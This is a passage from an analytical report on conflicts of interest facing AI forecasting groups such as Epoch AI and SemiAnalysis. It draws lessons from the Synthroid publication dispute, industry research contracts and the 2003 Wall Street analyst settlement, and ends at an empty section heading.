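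SemiAnalysis has to take similar care because it sells research to investors and to the chip companies it analyses. A buyer can't tell from an accurate estimate of TSMC's wafers whether it came from public evidence or a leak. According to SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices*, staff get yearly training on confidential information and need approval for every personal trade. The firm restricts their trading in hundreds of AI and chip companies, and in any other company that features heavily in a recent or planned article. A qualified supervisor reviews research for institutional investors before publication, but not the newsletter, which is open to everyone. SemiAnalysis also avoids giving share ratings or target prices, although an estimate of a company's future revenue can move its share price just as well.

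### Forecasters who invest their own or other people's money

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that AI could match human experts by about 2027 and would need enormous data centres. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, going further than groups that only sell forecasts to investors. The fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*).

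The fund grew to $45 billion and nearly collapsed in July 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that it had bought shares in memory manufacturers and data centre companies, borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. When the shares fell, banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner had to sell, which pushed prices down further. He finally sold most of the fund's public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below market value. The fund survived with $10 billion.

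The fund's results depend heavily on when a person invested. It told investors it was down 67% in July but still up 80% for the year. At those rates, $100 invested in January would have grown to about $545 by the end of June and fallen to $180 a month later, while $100 invested at the end of June would have fallen to $33.

The losses are poor evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI. A fund that borrows three dollars for every dollar of its own loses 67% of its capital if its holdings fall by about 17%, and chip shares can fall that far in a month without any change in how fast AI is improving. For the same reason, the earlier gains are weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

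The fund's official filings don't clearly show what Aschenbrenner thinks either. Its reported holdings fell 92% in the third quarter, but the filing "hides as much as it reveals", as Beren (2026) wrote in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*. Such filings cover mainly US-listed shares and certain options, leave out private stakes and short positions, and appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends. Aschenbrenner kept his large stake in Anthropic, so he hadn't stopped betting on AI.

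Investing gives a forecaster a strong reason to be right, and readers who know about the fund can guess which way he might lean. But he can lose money by announcing that he has changed his mind. If Aschenbrenner had concluded in June that AI progress was slowing, saying so would have reduced the value of his holdings before he could sell them. Full disclosure would also have cost the fund money, because rival traders worked out what it owned and bet against it. In the autumn he told investors that he might reduce the fund's exposure to Anthropic, while remaining strongly positive about its valuation, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Someone who heard only the praise could easily have assumed he was buying.

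Personal connections can also raise questions. During the July crisis, Aschenbrenner was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, while his fund held a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. Roytburg doesn't suggest that either misused confidential information. A fund in this position still needs rules on who may decide to trade Anthropic shares and when.

Aschenbrenner also donated $200,000 to Epoch in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Nat Friedman, who paid for the FrontierMath pilot, was an early backer of Aschenbrenner's fund. An investor in AI can benefit from a benchmark that makes progress visible, but Aschenbrenner's gift was tiny compared with his fund, and Epoch disclosed it.

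SemiAnalysis now also has an investment fund, SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, which filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 29 July 2026, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). The fund claimed exemptions meant for private funds with few or wealthy investors. SemiAnalysis's published trading rules cover its staff's own accounts but don't mention a fund, so they leave unclear whether the fund can trade on a report before subscribers receive it.

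Epoch's investments in AI and chip shares are a milder conflict of interest, because they are part of a diversified portfolio and the money supports a charity. Epoch discloses the policy, but not how much it holds or in which companies. The omission matters more now that its retainer clients can order forecasts of the AI market. Publishing the share of its savings in AI would let readers judge how serious the conflict is. Epoch could reduce the conflict by holding only broad index funds, which it would have no reason to trade around its own announcements.

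### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell again in October, as investors worried about high valuations and whether companies could keep spending so much on infrastructure. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, a December 2026 article from 24/7 Wall St.

Income from investors probably follows the market, but with a delay. If clients pay by the year, a market fall in October won't affect a research firm's income until those clients decide whether to renew. A large fund can also lose most of its money and still afford research. Hedge funds commonly charge about 2% of their assets a year, so one that shrank from $45 billion to $10 billion would still collect $200 million a year, down from $900 million. Small funds are more likely to close and cancel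 all their research contracts.

A falling market can also create demand for analysis, since investors who paid in 2025 to learn how long the boom could last may pay again in 2026 to find out whether it is over. Research firms would suffer most if investors lost interest in AI altogether, which could happen after several quiet years but is unlikely after two months of large losses.

Epoch has little investor income to lose, because most of its money comes from donations and only two of the 13 clients it lists are investment firms. Its largest grant came in October 2026, while AI shares were falling. Donations aren't entirely separate from the market, however, since Jaan Tallinn, one of Epoch's donors, was an early investor in Anthropic.

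A group that relied more on investors could lose income and savings at the same time. Suppose it gets 40% of its income from investors and 20% from AI companies. If investors halve their spending and AI companies cut theirs by a quarter, the group's income falls by 25%. If it also keeps a year's spending in savings, with 30% of that in chip shares, a fall in share prices like the one in autumn 2026 would reduce those savings by four weeks' spending. Epoch expects its AI shares to pay off when its work matters most. But forecasts are also valuable when investors and governments are trying to decide whether a boom has ended, and the shares would then be worth less.

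## Contract terms on publication, review and ownership

Researchers have the most bargaining power before a project starts, when neither side knows whether the results will embarrass the client. If they accept a restrictive publication clause, they may have to renegotiate it after the client has read the draft. In a well-known case, a drug company used one sentence in a contract to block publication of a study for years.

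### The thyroid drug study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to compare its thyroid drug, Synthroid, with three competitors. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by the company's claim that other versions weren't equivalent. Results Dong published in 1986 had favoured Synthroid, and both sides expected the new study to do the same. The company paid $250,000 for the study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997).

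Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, reconstructed the dispute in *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997). Dong signed the contract in May 1988. It made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The University of California forbade such clauses and allowed sponsors at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 days if they were applying for a patent. But until 1993 it had no general requirement for a central office to check these contracts, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

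By the end of 1990 she had given 22 women each of the four drugs in random order, for at least six weeks at a time, and had found the drugs equivalent by the Food and Drug Administration's general criteria. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. The company's staff had inspected the work about three times a year and had agreed to the statistical methods they later criticised. Two university investigations found only minor problems with the study.

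JAMA accepted the paper and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. By then Boots was trying to sell its drug business, which BASF bought that March for $1.4 billion, and bad news about Synthroid could have lowered the price. A university lawyer had earlier told Dong that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but another now told her that the university wouldn't defend her team if Boots sued. She withdrew the paper on 13 January.

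That July, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data without crediting her team, and reached the opposite conclusion, which favoured the company. Their lead author was an associate editor of the journal that printed it. Dong's team couldn't reply with its own paper because of the contract clause. When the American Thyroid Association debated whether to ask the company to let the team publish, her senior co-author stayed away, partly because the contract barred him from discussing the study.

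The company agreed to let the paper be published in November 1996, after the Wall Street Journal ran a critical article and the Food and Drug Administration ruled that the company had misbranded Synthroid. JAMA published the paper unchanged in April 1997.

Dong's team estimated that switching to the cheaper drugs could save $356 million a year, and the Los Angeles Times put the cost of the delay at more than $2 billion. The $2 billion figure is probably too high, because doctors wouldn't have switched all those patients at once. Even in 1997, a specialist told the newspaper that patients should stay on their current drug. But if only a tenth of the savings had been realistic, the delay would still have cost about $220 million, almost 900 times the price of the study.

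Rennie wasn't neutral, since he worked at UCSF and his journal had accepted the paper. But he also criticised his own side, calling Dong naive and the university overawed by the money at stake. He conceded that individual patients' levels of one important hormone differed between the drugs, even though the averages were similar. If Dong had had the right to publish, doctors could have debated these differences in 1991.

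Rennie thought the university could have asked a judge whether the clause was enforceable, and he doubted that Boots would have sued a university that stood by its researchers. A forecasting group with 20 staff would take a bigger risk, because a long lawsuit could use up its savings even if the group won.

### Seven clauses in weak and strong versions

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
| --- | --- | --- |
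| Ownership | The client owns the data, the results and anything the researchers build along the way | The researchers own their work and the client may use it |
| Right to publish | The researchers need the client's written consent | The researchers may publish whatever they find after a fixed date |
| Client review | The client may take as long as it likes and insist on changes | The client has 30 days to point out factual errors and its own secrets |
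| Naming the sponsor | The researchers may name the client only if it agrees | The researchers name the client in every publication and tell contributors before they join |
| Use of the researchers' name | The client may quote them as it likes | The client must link to the full report, and the researchers may correct it in public |
| Confidentiality | Everything about the project is secret for ever | Only information that the client has marked is secret, with exceptions and an end date |
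| Termination | The client may cancel at any time and take all the work | The client pays for the work done, which the researchers may keep and publish |

Outsiders rarely see such clauses in a signed contract. US Right to Know, a consumer group that investigates the food industry, sent 129 freedom-of-information requests between 2015 and 2018 and received 87,013 pages, including five of Coca-Cola's agreements with American and Canadian universities. Five agreements are too few to represent industry funding, or even Coca-Cola's, but they contain both weak and strong clauses.

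### Ownership and the right to publish

A client who owns everything the project produces can keep new data out of the researchers' database. The US government's special-works clause creates the same problem. The contract should list what the group had before the project began, so the client can't later claim that too.

Researchers also need to see all the data. In 2002 a team at Duke University published a survey of US medical schools' agreements with drug companies. Duke Health reported that, for trials involving several hospitals, a median of only 1% of agreements required that authors have independent access to all the results. Most agreements gave researchers access only to the data from their own site. A forecasting group would be in the same position if a client recruited half the forecasters itself and passed on only the average of their forecasts.

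Epoch AI's consultation terms let its staff reuse general ideas they remember from working with a client, provided they don't identify the client as the source. Some rule like this is necessary because analysts can't forget what they have learned. But a client's most valuable secret may be a general idea, such as the fact that a popular training method has stopped working, so the rule could deter the clients who know most.

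A policy of publishing is weaker than a contractual right to publish, because only the contract binds the client. Epoch AI commits to publishing all its research by default, but it can still sign a contract that forbids publication.

Coca-Cola told The BMJ (2019) that it does "not have the right to prevent the publication of research results". Its agreements mostly support this. But a 2012 agreement with the Pennington Biomedical Research Center in Louisiana required both sides' written approval for any publication before the final report. Such a clause does little harm if the report has a deadline and the client can't refuse to accept it. Without a deadline, a client who keeps asking for more analysis can postpone publication for years. A contract can prevent this by allowing publication from a fixed date, such as 60 days after the client receives the draft.

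A contract with the client may protect the group without protecting its staff. Metcalf observed that private research organisations believe they own what their employees write. He had heard of a researcher whose employer allegedly ordered a paper withdrawn from a 1996 conference, apparently for its own reasons. Forecasters who want to be free to publish need a publication clause in their employment contracts too.

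### Client review and the sponsor's name

A Coca-Cola agreement in South Carolina let the company delay publication by up to 120 days to protect a patent or other commercial interests. A delay that long would keep a forecast for the coming year unpublished for about a third of that year.

Whether the sponsor's comments are binding can matter more than how long the review lasts. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined documents for 42 clinical trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The researchers had to comply with the sponsor's comments on their papers in 13 of the trials and could ignore them in 14. A sponsor whose comments are binding can have any conclusion it dislikes removed, so it doesn't need a veto over publication.

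The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets equal funding for its main programme from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. These sponsors help set its priorities but do not choose research teams, oversee studies or review results before publication, the institute's president, Daniel Greenbaum, told a workshop described in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). The institute publishes all the results, with a commentary by a separate review committee.

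The two sponsors often want different answers, so each has reason to support a rule that stops the other from influencing the results. A forecasting group with a single client will find that rule harder to negotiate. The rule would also exclude useful corrections. For example, a power company may know that a planned data centre has already been cancelled. The group can get most of the benefits of both independence and outside corrections by accepting comments only in writing and publishing a list of the changes it makes in response.

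The contractor should have a right of review as well as the client. When a client issues the report itself, its staff can easily change an electronic copy. Metcalf explained that Mathematica insists on checking the final version. Its internal reviewers also look for signs of client pressure on the content.

A payment schedule can undermine even a strong review clause. If the client pays the last 40% of the fee only when it accepts the report, the group may soften its wording to get paid. It would be safer to make the final payment due when the group delivers a report that covers the agreed questions, whatever its conclusions.

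If a contract's disclosure clause is weak, readers may not learn who paid for the work until it suits the client, as happened with FrontierMath. One of Coca-Cola's agreements let researchers add a standard line about the company's funding to some reports and press releases only if the company asked for it. Journals usually require authors to name their sponsors anyway, but AI forecasting groups often publish on their own websites, where nobody else enforces such a rule.

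Readers need to know the terms as well as the sponsor's name. A paper from one of the studies in South Carolina described the money as an "unrestricted research grant" from Coca-Cola. The university's director of research contracts had written in an email that the study wasn't unrestricted, and that such agreements gave the company a substantial say in how researchers ran the study and handled the results. He considered this normal for industry research. Attaching the publication and review clauses to each report would show readers what powers the sponsor had, and would rarely reveal anything commercially sensitive.

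### Quotation, secrecy and cancellation

A client often pays for a group's reputation as well as its answer. Suppose a panel finds that a new AI model would slightly raise the risk of cyberattacks, but would raise it a lot if the company dropped a particular safeguard. The client could quote only the first finding in a press release. Greenbaum said that regulators and industry advocates had quoted the Health Effects Institute's work this way, and that the institute writes to them to explain what it did and didn't conclude.

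Such a letter is possible because the institute's reports are public. If the report is private, a group that corrects its client may breach its duty of confidentiality. Epoch AI prevents much of this problem by barring consultation clients from referring to it in public without written consent. A client who breaks this rule should also lose the right to confidentiality, so that the group can publish the passage the client left out.

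The usual weakness of confidentiality clauses is that they cover too much. Epoch AI's terms make exceptions for information that the other side already had, that becomes public, or that a third party was free to pass on. They don't mention information that Epoch later works out for itself, which many confidentiality agreements exempt. If a client told an analyst how much power its new data centre uses, and a colleague then got the same figure from satellite images, Epoch might have to show that the analyst hadn't told the colleague. An explicit exception, together with a dated record of the colleague's calculation, would make the estimate much safer to publish. The terms also set no end date for the duty of confidentiality, although an AI company's secrets may be worthless in two years.

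Confidentiality is most dangerous when researchers discover a risk to other people. Nancy Olivieri, a doctor testing a drug meant to remove iron from the body, found that iron was building up in patients' livers. She had signed a confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer, which disputed her interpretation and tried to stop her from presenting the results at a meeting, but she presented them anyway. When Rennie later asked her about it, she feared a lawsuit and, on her lawyer's advice, wouldn't speak to him.

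A group that tests unreleased AI models could face the same choice if it found that a model gave usable help with a biological weapon. The contract should specify which authorities the group may tell and how soon, even if the group can't tell the public. OpenAI has published information on the confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers, who work on subjects including biosecurity, cybersecurity and scheming. Testers can use such information when they negotiate with other AI companies, and readers can use it to judge what a tester might have had to leave out.

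A funder may be able to block publication by cancelling the contract. Coca-Cola, for example, could cancel its South Carolina agreement with 15 days' notice, without giving a reason, and require the researchers to return or destroy its confidential information. If it cancelled its agreement with the Pennington centre, the centre would have had to hand over all its unfinished work. The emails that US Right to Know obtained contain no evidence that Coca-Cola used these powers to hide a result. But the company seems to have dropped one health programme without communicating with the researchers for several months, and they had to ask whether they could keep what they had developed.

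A right to cancel does the most damage when the client can also see early results. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that sponsors could stop 23 of the 42 Danish trials for any reason, and could definitely see the data during the trial in eight. Boots asked Dong for early results from a separate laboratory comparison in January 1989, when a competitor was trying to get its drug onto Massachusetts's approved list. She refused because answering would have revealed which tablets were which and ruined the comparison.

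Forecasting clients may ask for early results too, and the reason can be innocent, such as a board meeting. But a client who can still cancel after seeing a panel's first-round forecasts can, in effect, veto the project for less than its full price. The group should either withhold all forecasts until the project is finished or end the client's right to cancel once the first forecasts arrive.

Some weak clauses are just a company's standard wording, and researchers can get them removed by asking. In an agreement for an "unrestricted grant", Coca-Cola proposed to approve or reject any communication by the University of Toronto about their relationship. John Sievenpiper, a professor there, objected that this was very restrictive for an unrestricted grant. After many emails, the company agreed that the two sides would "consult with each other in good faith". Sievenpiper already had a relationship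 with Coca-Cola, so a new grantee might have won a smaller concession.

### Metcalf's release-all clause

Mathematica did a limited amount of research for private clients who wanted the reports kept confidential unless they gave permission to publish. Metcalf said in his 1998 address that Mathematica accepted this on one condition: a client that referred to the research in any way, or released any part of it, had to release the whole report as Mathematica had written it.

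This works well against misleading quotation. The client with the cybersecurity forecast couldn't publish the reassuring half without also publishing the warning about the safeguard. It could still publish nothing, but then it would get no publicity from Mathematica's name.

The clause fails when a client buys several studies. Metcalf gave the example of an organisation that runs a training programme in ten places and commissions a separate evaluation of each. The programme works in five. If the organisation releases only those five reports, in full, it has kept to the clause and every report is honest, but the programme appears to the public to work everywhere. Metcalf said this criticism of his company's clause was justified.

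### Selective release in numbers

The same thing can happen with forecasts. Suppose a client commissions many separate panels to estimate the chance that AI will do most of the work of tax accountants by 2035. The panels are honest. Their forecasts average 50%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they differ) of 10 percentage points, and follow a bell curve. The client releases only the forecasts above 50%. The average of the published forecasts is then

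50 + 10 × √(2/π) ≈ 58%.

More generally, if honest forecasts have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the client releases only those above a cut-off *c*, the published average is

*μ* + *σ* × *φ*(*z*) / (1 − *Φ*(*z*)), where *z* = (*c* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *φ*(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and *Φ*(*z*) is the share of the curve below it.

| Forecasts the client releases | Share published | Published average |
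| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 50% |
| Those above 40% | 84% | 53% |
| Those above 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Those above 60% | 16% | 65% |

Buying more forecasts makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the client releases 50 forecasts, all above 50%, a reader calculating the usual 95% margin of error will put the average between about 56% and 60%, well above the true figure of 50%. A client with less money could commission three panels and publish only the highest forecast, which would average between 58% and 59%.

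The distortion is proportional to how much honest forecasters disagree. With a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, releasing only the upper half would raise the average by 1.6 points. Selective release is therefore a small problem for forecasts of next month's chip exports but a large one for forecasts of AI's long-term effects, on which careful people disagree widely.

Readers can correct for much of the bias from selective publication if they know how many forecasts the client bought. If a client commissions ten forecasts and publishes the highest five, the median of all ten is halfway between the lowest published forecast and the highest unpublished one. The lowest published forecast is therefore a much better guide to that median than the published average is. Readers who don't know the total can't tell this client from one that commissioned five forecasts and published them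 all.

The US National Institutes of Health requires researchers to register every clinical trial it funds within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and to report a summary of the results within a year of the trial's main completion date, according to the National Academies. A forecasting group could keep a similar public list of commissioned forecasts, with each client, question and expected publication date, so that readers could see when a report was missing. Some clients would object that the question alone reveals their plans, but the group could at least publish the number of commissions from each client every year.

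### Choosing between advice and evidence in advance

Metcalf proposed that research organisations make clients choose between two kinds of contract, so that clients couldn't wait to see the findings before deciding whether to keep them secret. A client could buy confidential consulting and give up the right to show it to anyone as evidence, or buy research meant to influence other people, which the organisation would publish whatever the outcome.

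Epoch AI's consultation terms are close to the first option, since clients may use the advice only inside their own business unless Epoch consents to wider use. If Epoch consents whenever a client wants to share a flattering passage, the problem that Metcalf wanted to solve returns. Epoch could instead consent only if the client releases the whole analysis and any other analysis it bought on the same question.

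A client could get around Metcalf's rule by buying the two contracts one after the other. It could order a confidential forecast, then pay for a public study of the same question only if the answer suited it. To prevent this, a group could refuse to do public work for a client on a question it had recently advised that client about. A milder rule would be to disclose the earlier advice in the public report, which the consulting contract would have to allow.

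The rule also doesn't fit every honest client. Metcalf noted that lawyers are a difficult case, because they have a duty to represent their client and may commission a study before deciding whether to use it in court. Epoch's report for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a private analysis with public data, doesn't fit either category. It still meets the purpose of the rule fairly well, because others can analyse the same data and publish an inconvenient conclusion.

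Contracts with foundations may need such terms as much as contracts with companies do. In Metcalf's experience, foundations that commissioned research wanted as much control over its release as possible, more to promote their own programmes than to bury bad results. They also had little patience with researchers' caveats. But they accepted the principle of publication rights fairly quickly, perhaps because they were used to making grants. An AI forecasting group that works for its own main donor should therefore negotiate these clauses, even if doing so is awkward.

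Metcalf expected many private clients to resist, but he believed they were moving towards publication whatever the results. After the Synthroid scandal, drug companies seemed to be starting to let researchers publish without first getting permission.

### How common restrictive clauses are

The best evidence on research contracts comes from medicine, and it doesn't support Metcalf's optimism. In Denmark, 91% of industry trials approved in 1994 and 1995 restricted the researchers' right to publish, as did 93% of those approved in 2004. In their sample from 2012 and 2013, Paludan-Müller and colleagues found restrictions in 29 of the 32 trials that industry fully sponsored (91%), but in only one of the ten that it partly sponsored. They also found that none of the information given to patients in the restricted trials mentioned the restrictions.

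These figures include mild restrictions as well as vetoes, which most medical schools say they would refuse. *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005), an article for psychiatrists, describes a 2004 survey by Michelle Mello and colleagues of the administrators who negotiate trial agreements with companies at US medical schools. Of the 122 schools approached, 107 took part, and about 85% of those said they wouldn't let a sponsor revise a paper or decide whether to publish it. The administrators agreed much less about other clauses. Half would let the sponsor draft the paper, and 41% would let it stop researchers from sharing data with outsiders after the trial.

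Administrators may describe their standards more favourably than their contracts justify. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) instead examined trial protocols, the detailed plans that researchers submit to ethics committees. Their sample covered 647 trials with industry involvement that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 protocols mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to reject papers or at least to review them.

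That result is compatible with Mello's, because a school can refuse vetoes and still allow reviews. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to count vetoes and reviews separately, but combined them because the contracts' wording was often too ambiguous to tell them apart. Such wording is a risk for anyone signing a contract, because the sponsor's lawyers can argue that it grants a veto.

Of the 268 trials that had a known agreement and led to a paper, 197 had a paper that didn't mention the agreement. Another 25 papers suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol contained a restriction. Some researchers may have negotiated better terms after writing the protocol, and the study couldn't detect this. Even so, a statement of independence in a paper is weak evidence of what the contract allowed.

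Suppression seems to be much rarer than the clauses that permit it. In a survey of 2,167 life scientists, published alongside the thyroid study, nearly 20% said they had delayed publication by more than six months. Of those, 28% said one reason was to slow the spread of unwanted results, which is about 5% of the whole sample. Rennie pointed out that the survey didn't show whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay. The figure also leaves out researchers who avoided studying a question because they expected the sponsor to dislike the answer.

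AI forecasting groups may well accept worse terms than medical schools do. The schools that Mello surveyed had administrators who negotiated contracts, and their researchers published in journals that could ask about the sponsor's role. A forecasting group may have neither safeguard, and an AI company's lawyers will probably write the first draft of the contract. UCSF had lawyers and a rule against sponsor vetoes, but Dong still signed a contract with a veto because UCSF did not require anyone to read it first.

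## Separating paid work from public research inside an organisation

Even if a contract guarantees a group's right to publish whatever it finds, the staff can still guess what the client hopes they will find. Suppose a power company that wants to build more plants pays for a forecast of electricity demand. An analyst who wants the company to hire the group again next year may spend longer looking for mistakes in a low forecast than in a high one, even if nobody asks them to.

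### How small choices add up

Suppose the analyst's forecast of AI's power demand in 2030 depends on five assumptions that could reasonably go either way, such as how long companies will keep old chips running. Each choice raises or lowers the forecast by 10 gigawatts from a starting point of 100. An analyst who picks the higher option half the time will produce 100 gigawatts on average. One who picks it 70% of the time will average

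100 + 5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 120 gigawatts.

The analyst could defend each of those choices. Unbiased forecasts made this way would also vary, with a standard deviation of about 22 gigawatts, so a reader with a single report couldn't tell a bias of 20 gigawatts from ordinary disagreement. A clause limiting the client's review wouldn't help, because the client has no reason to object to a draft it likes.

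Companies that might become clients can have the same effect. Google paid for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which opens with a note offering similar evaluations to other developers. Epoch still reported that the model showed limited creativity and sometimes struggled with citations. But the report also advertised Epoch's services, and Epoch knew that potential clients might read it. Only some of them would want a candid evaluator.

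### Epoch's tests for accepting clients

Epoch AI has published the questions it asks when choosing whom to work with. Sevilla's statement of 5 June 2025 listed five, and Epoch's funding page now lists six. The new one is whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over publishable outputs.

Epoch hasn't said when it added this question. An older version of the page, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, lists no gifts after January 2025 and has no tests, only a general commitment to impartial research. The version with six questions lists grants from October 2026, so the sixth question probably appeared between June 2025 and late 2026. Epoch was already following the principle by then, since it claimed full editorial control in its evaluation of Grok 4 and made a similar statement in its evaluation of Google's model, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates to 9 October 2025.

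OpenAI's FrontierMath contract could easily have passed the original five tests. OpenAI makes important decisions about AI, and Epoch could publish the scores. But Epoch needed permission to name its sponsor. That is hard to reconcile with its explanation of the sixth test, that Epoch should always be able to say what it believes "transparently and freely".

Epoch has also made its disclosure promise more specific. In June 2025 it promised a high level of transparency, except about matters such as upcoming regulation and company secrets. It now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, both of which readers of a paid evaluation need to know about.

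Suppose an AI company offers Epoch $400,000 for a six-month study of whether a shortage of memory chips will slow AI's growth before 2030. The company will share its confidential purchasing plans. The full report will be private, but Epoch may publish a summary based only on public data.

| Epoch's question | Answer for this commission |
| --- | --- |
| Will the partner make important decisions about AI? | Yes, including how many chips to buy |
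| Will the project deepen Epoch's understanding of AI? | Yes, because a memory shortage could limit AI's growth |
| Will Epoch release the work publicly? | Only a summary without the best evidence |
| Will Epoch have full editorial independence over publishable outputs? | On paper, yes, but only for the summary |
| Will Epoch learn from the partner? | Yes, from its purchasing plans |
| Is it a good deal? | Yes, if two researchers can do it for about $240,000 |

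Epoch would learn a lot from the purchasing plans in this project, but it couldn't publish them. If the plans showed that the shortage would be much worse than public data suggest, Epoch would have to publish a forecast it no longer believed or publish nothing. Its editorial independence would then be of very little use, even though the company hadn't changed any of its text.

The price also conflicts with publication, because the company might want a discount if the report is public. The first question favours clients with a lot of influence over AI, who may also have the most to gain from a particular answer.

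Epoch doesn't say which question should take priority in such a conflict. It could accept commissions that lead to a publication only if it keeps editorial independence. In this case, it would take the money only if it could publish its actual forecast, though the purchasing plans could stay secret.

The tests are much less useful for private advice, which may produce no publishable output for Epoch to control. They also don't cover who should do the work, who should check it, or how much of Epoch's income may come from one client.

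### The 2003 settlement with investment banks

The best-documented attempt to separate paid work from research inside organisations is the settlement that followed the scandal over Wall Street's share recommendations. Investment banks employed both analysts, who advised investors on which shares to buy, and bankers, who earned fees from the companies that issued those shares. US regulators alleged that bankers had influenced analysts' pay and promised companies favourable research, and that analysts had helped win banking business.

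Ten banks settled in April 2003 without admitting or denying the allegations. They agreed to pay $1,387.5 million, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Of this, $875 million was penalties and repaid gains, $432.5 million was for independent research, and $80 million was for investor education. Two more banks accepted substantially the same terms in 2004.

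The banks also had to build a firewall between the two departments. A forecasting group could use equivalents of most of the firewall's rules.

| Rule for the banks | Equivalent in a forecasting group |
| --- | --- |
| Analysts and bankers work in physically separate departments | Different people look after clients and reach the conclusions |
| Analysts' pay doesn't depend on banking revenue or bankers' opinions | Researchers' pay doesn't depend on sales or clients' opinions |
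| Senior managers set the research budget without input from bankers | Managers set the public research budget without input from the people who sell |
| Bankers have no say in which companies analysts cover | The people who sell can't start or cancel a public report |
| Analysts don't help to win banking business | Researchers don't help to sell commissions |
| Banks publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets | The group publishes its past forecasts and marks the paid ones |

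For five years, each bank also had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms. An outside consultant made the final decisions about buying it, so the bank couldn't just choose firms that agreed with its own analysts.

### What happened to recommendations and research

GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) reviewed ten studies of the settlement and of related industry-wide rules that regulators introduced from 2002. Six examined whether recommendations had become less optimistic, and five found that they had. The exception, a working paper by Leslie Boni, found more optimism after the settlement but didn't control for differences between analysts.

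The largest change appears in a study by Brad Barber and colleagues of recommendations from January 1996 to June 2003. Investment banks and brokers at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell, but by June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. The settlement can't have caused most of this fall, which began in mid-2000, almost three years before it. Share prices were also collapsing after the dot-com boom, so analysts had good reason to become more pessimistic.

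Comparisons between groups of analysts are more convincing, because the falling market affected all of them. Barber and colleagues found that after the first new rules, buy recommendations fell more sharply at the settling banks than elsewhere. Yuyan Guan and colleagues compared recommendations on the same shares from 1998 to 2007 and found that after the reforms, analysts at the settling banks were less optimistic on average than other analysts.

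Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, tested the conflict of interest more directly. They compared analysts whose firms had recently helped a company issue securities with analysts whose firms hadn't. From November 2000 to August 2002, the first group was more likely to recommend buying the company's shares. From September 2002 to December 2004, that difference largely disappeared, but the first group was still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations.

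This reluctance would make sense if analysts were still anticipating what clients wanted. The rules kept bankers out of decisions about pay, but analysts still knew which companies were clients. An innocent explanation is also possible, since banks may choose to work with companies they think well of, and their analysts may agree.

Reducing bias didn't clearly improve the research. Kadan and colleagues found that recommendations became less informative overall, although optimistic ones became more informative. GAO reported that studies disagreed about whether the reforms made analysts' earnings forecasts more accurate. A forecasting group should therefore measure accuracy separately from bias when it evaluates its own firewall.

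The effect on the amount of research is much less certain. In *Time to Move On*, Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, says a 2022 study by SEC staff confirmed that analysts were covering fewer companies, particularly smaller ones. He attributes the decline to several causes. Weakening the link between research and banking fees may have been one of them, but a decline observed almost 20 years later isn't enough to establish how much it contributed. The requirement to provide independent research had also expired for most of the banks in July 2009.

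Forecasting groups that fund public research with profits from client work have a similar problem, because cutting all financial links between the two would end the subsidy. They can keep the subsidy by putting all profits into a common fund and setting the research budget a year ahead, so that a public report doesn't depend on whether a particular client renews its contract.

### The end of the settlement

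The settlement's firewall rules have ended. In 2010 a court removed several of them, including the ban on bankers' input into analysts' pay, because similar industry rules already existed. But it refused to let bankers ask analysts about general market trends without a chaperone, as Posner wrote for the law firm Cooley. The banks later asked to end the remaining rules, and the SEC consented on 5 December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A judge granted the request in Morgan Stanley's case on 16 December, according to court records at NYU.

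Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision, particularly the loss of the chaperones. Cook replied that FINRA's own rules still require barriers between bankers and analysts, and also cover more than 250 firms that the settlement never did. He pointed to a proposed share offering in 2014, when analysts at several of the settling banks improperly helped to seek the business while the settlement was in force. The case shows that analysts may still try to please a client when a firewall forbids it, but Cook was defending his own organisation's rules, and the case doesn't show how many other breaches the settlement prevented.

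### Which rules work in a group of 20

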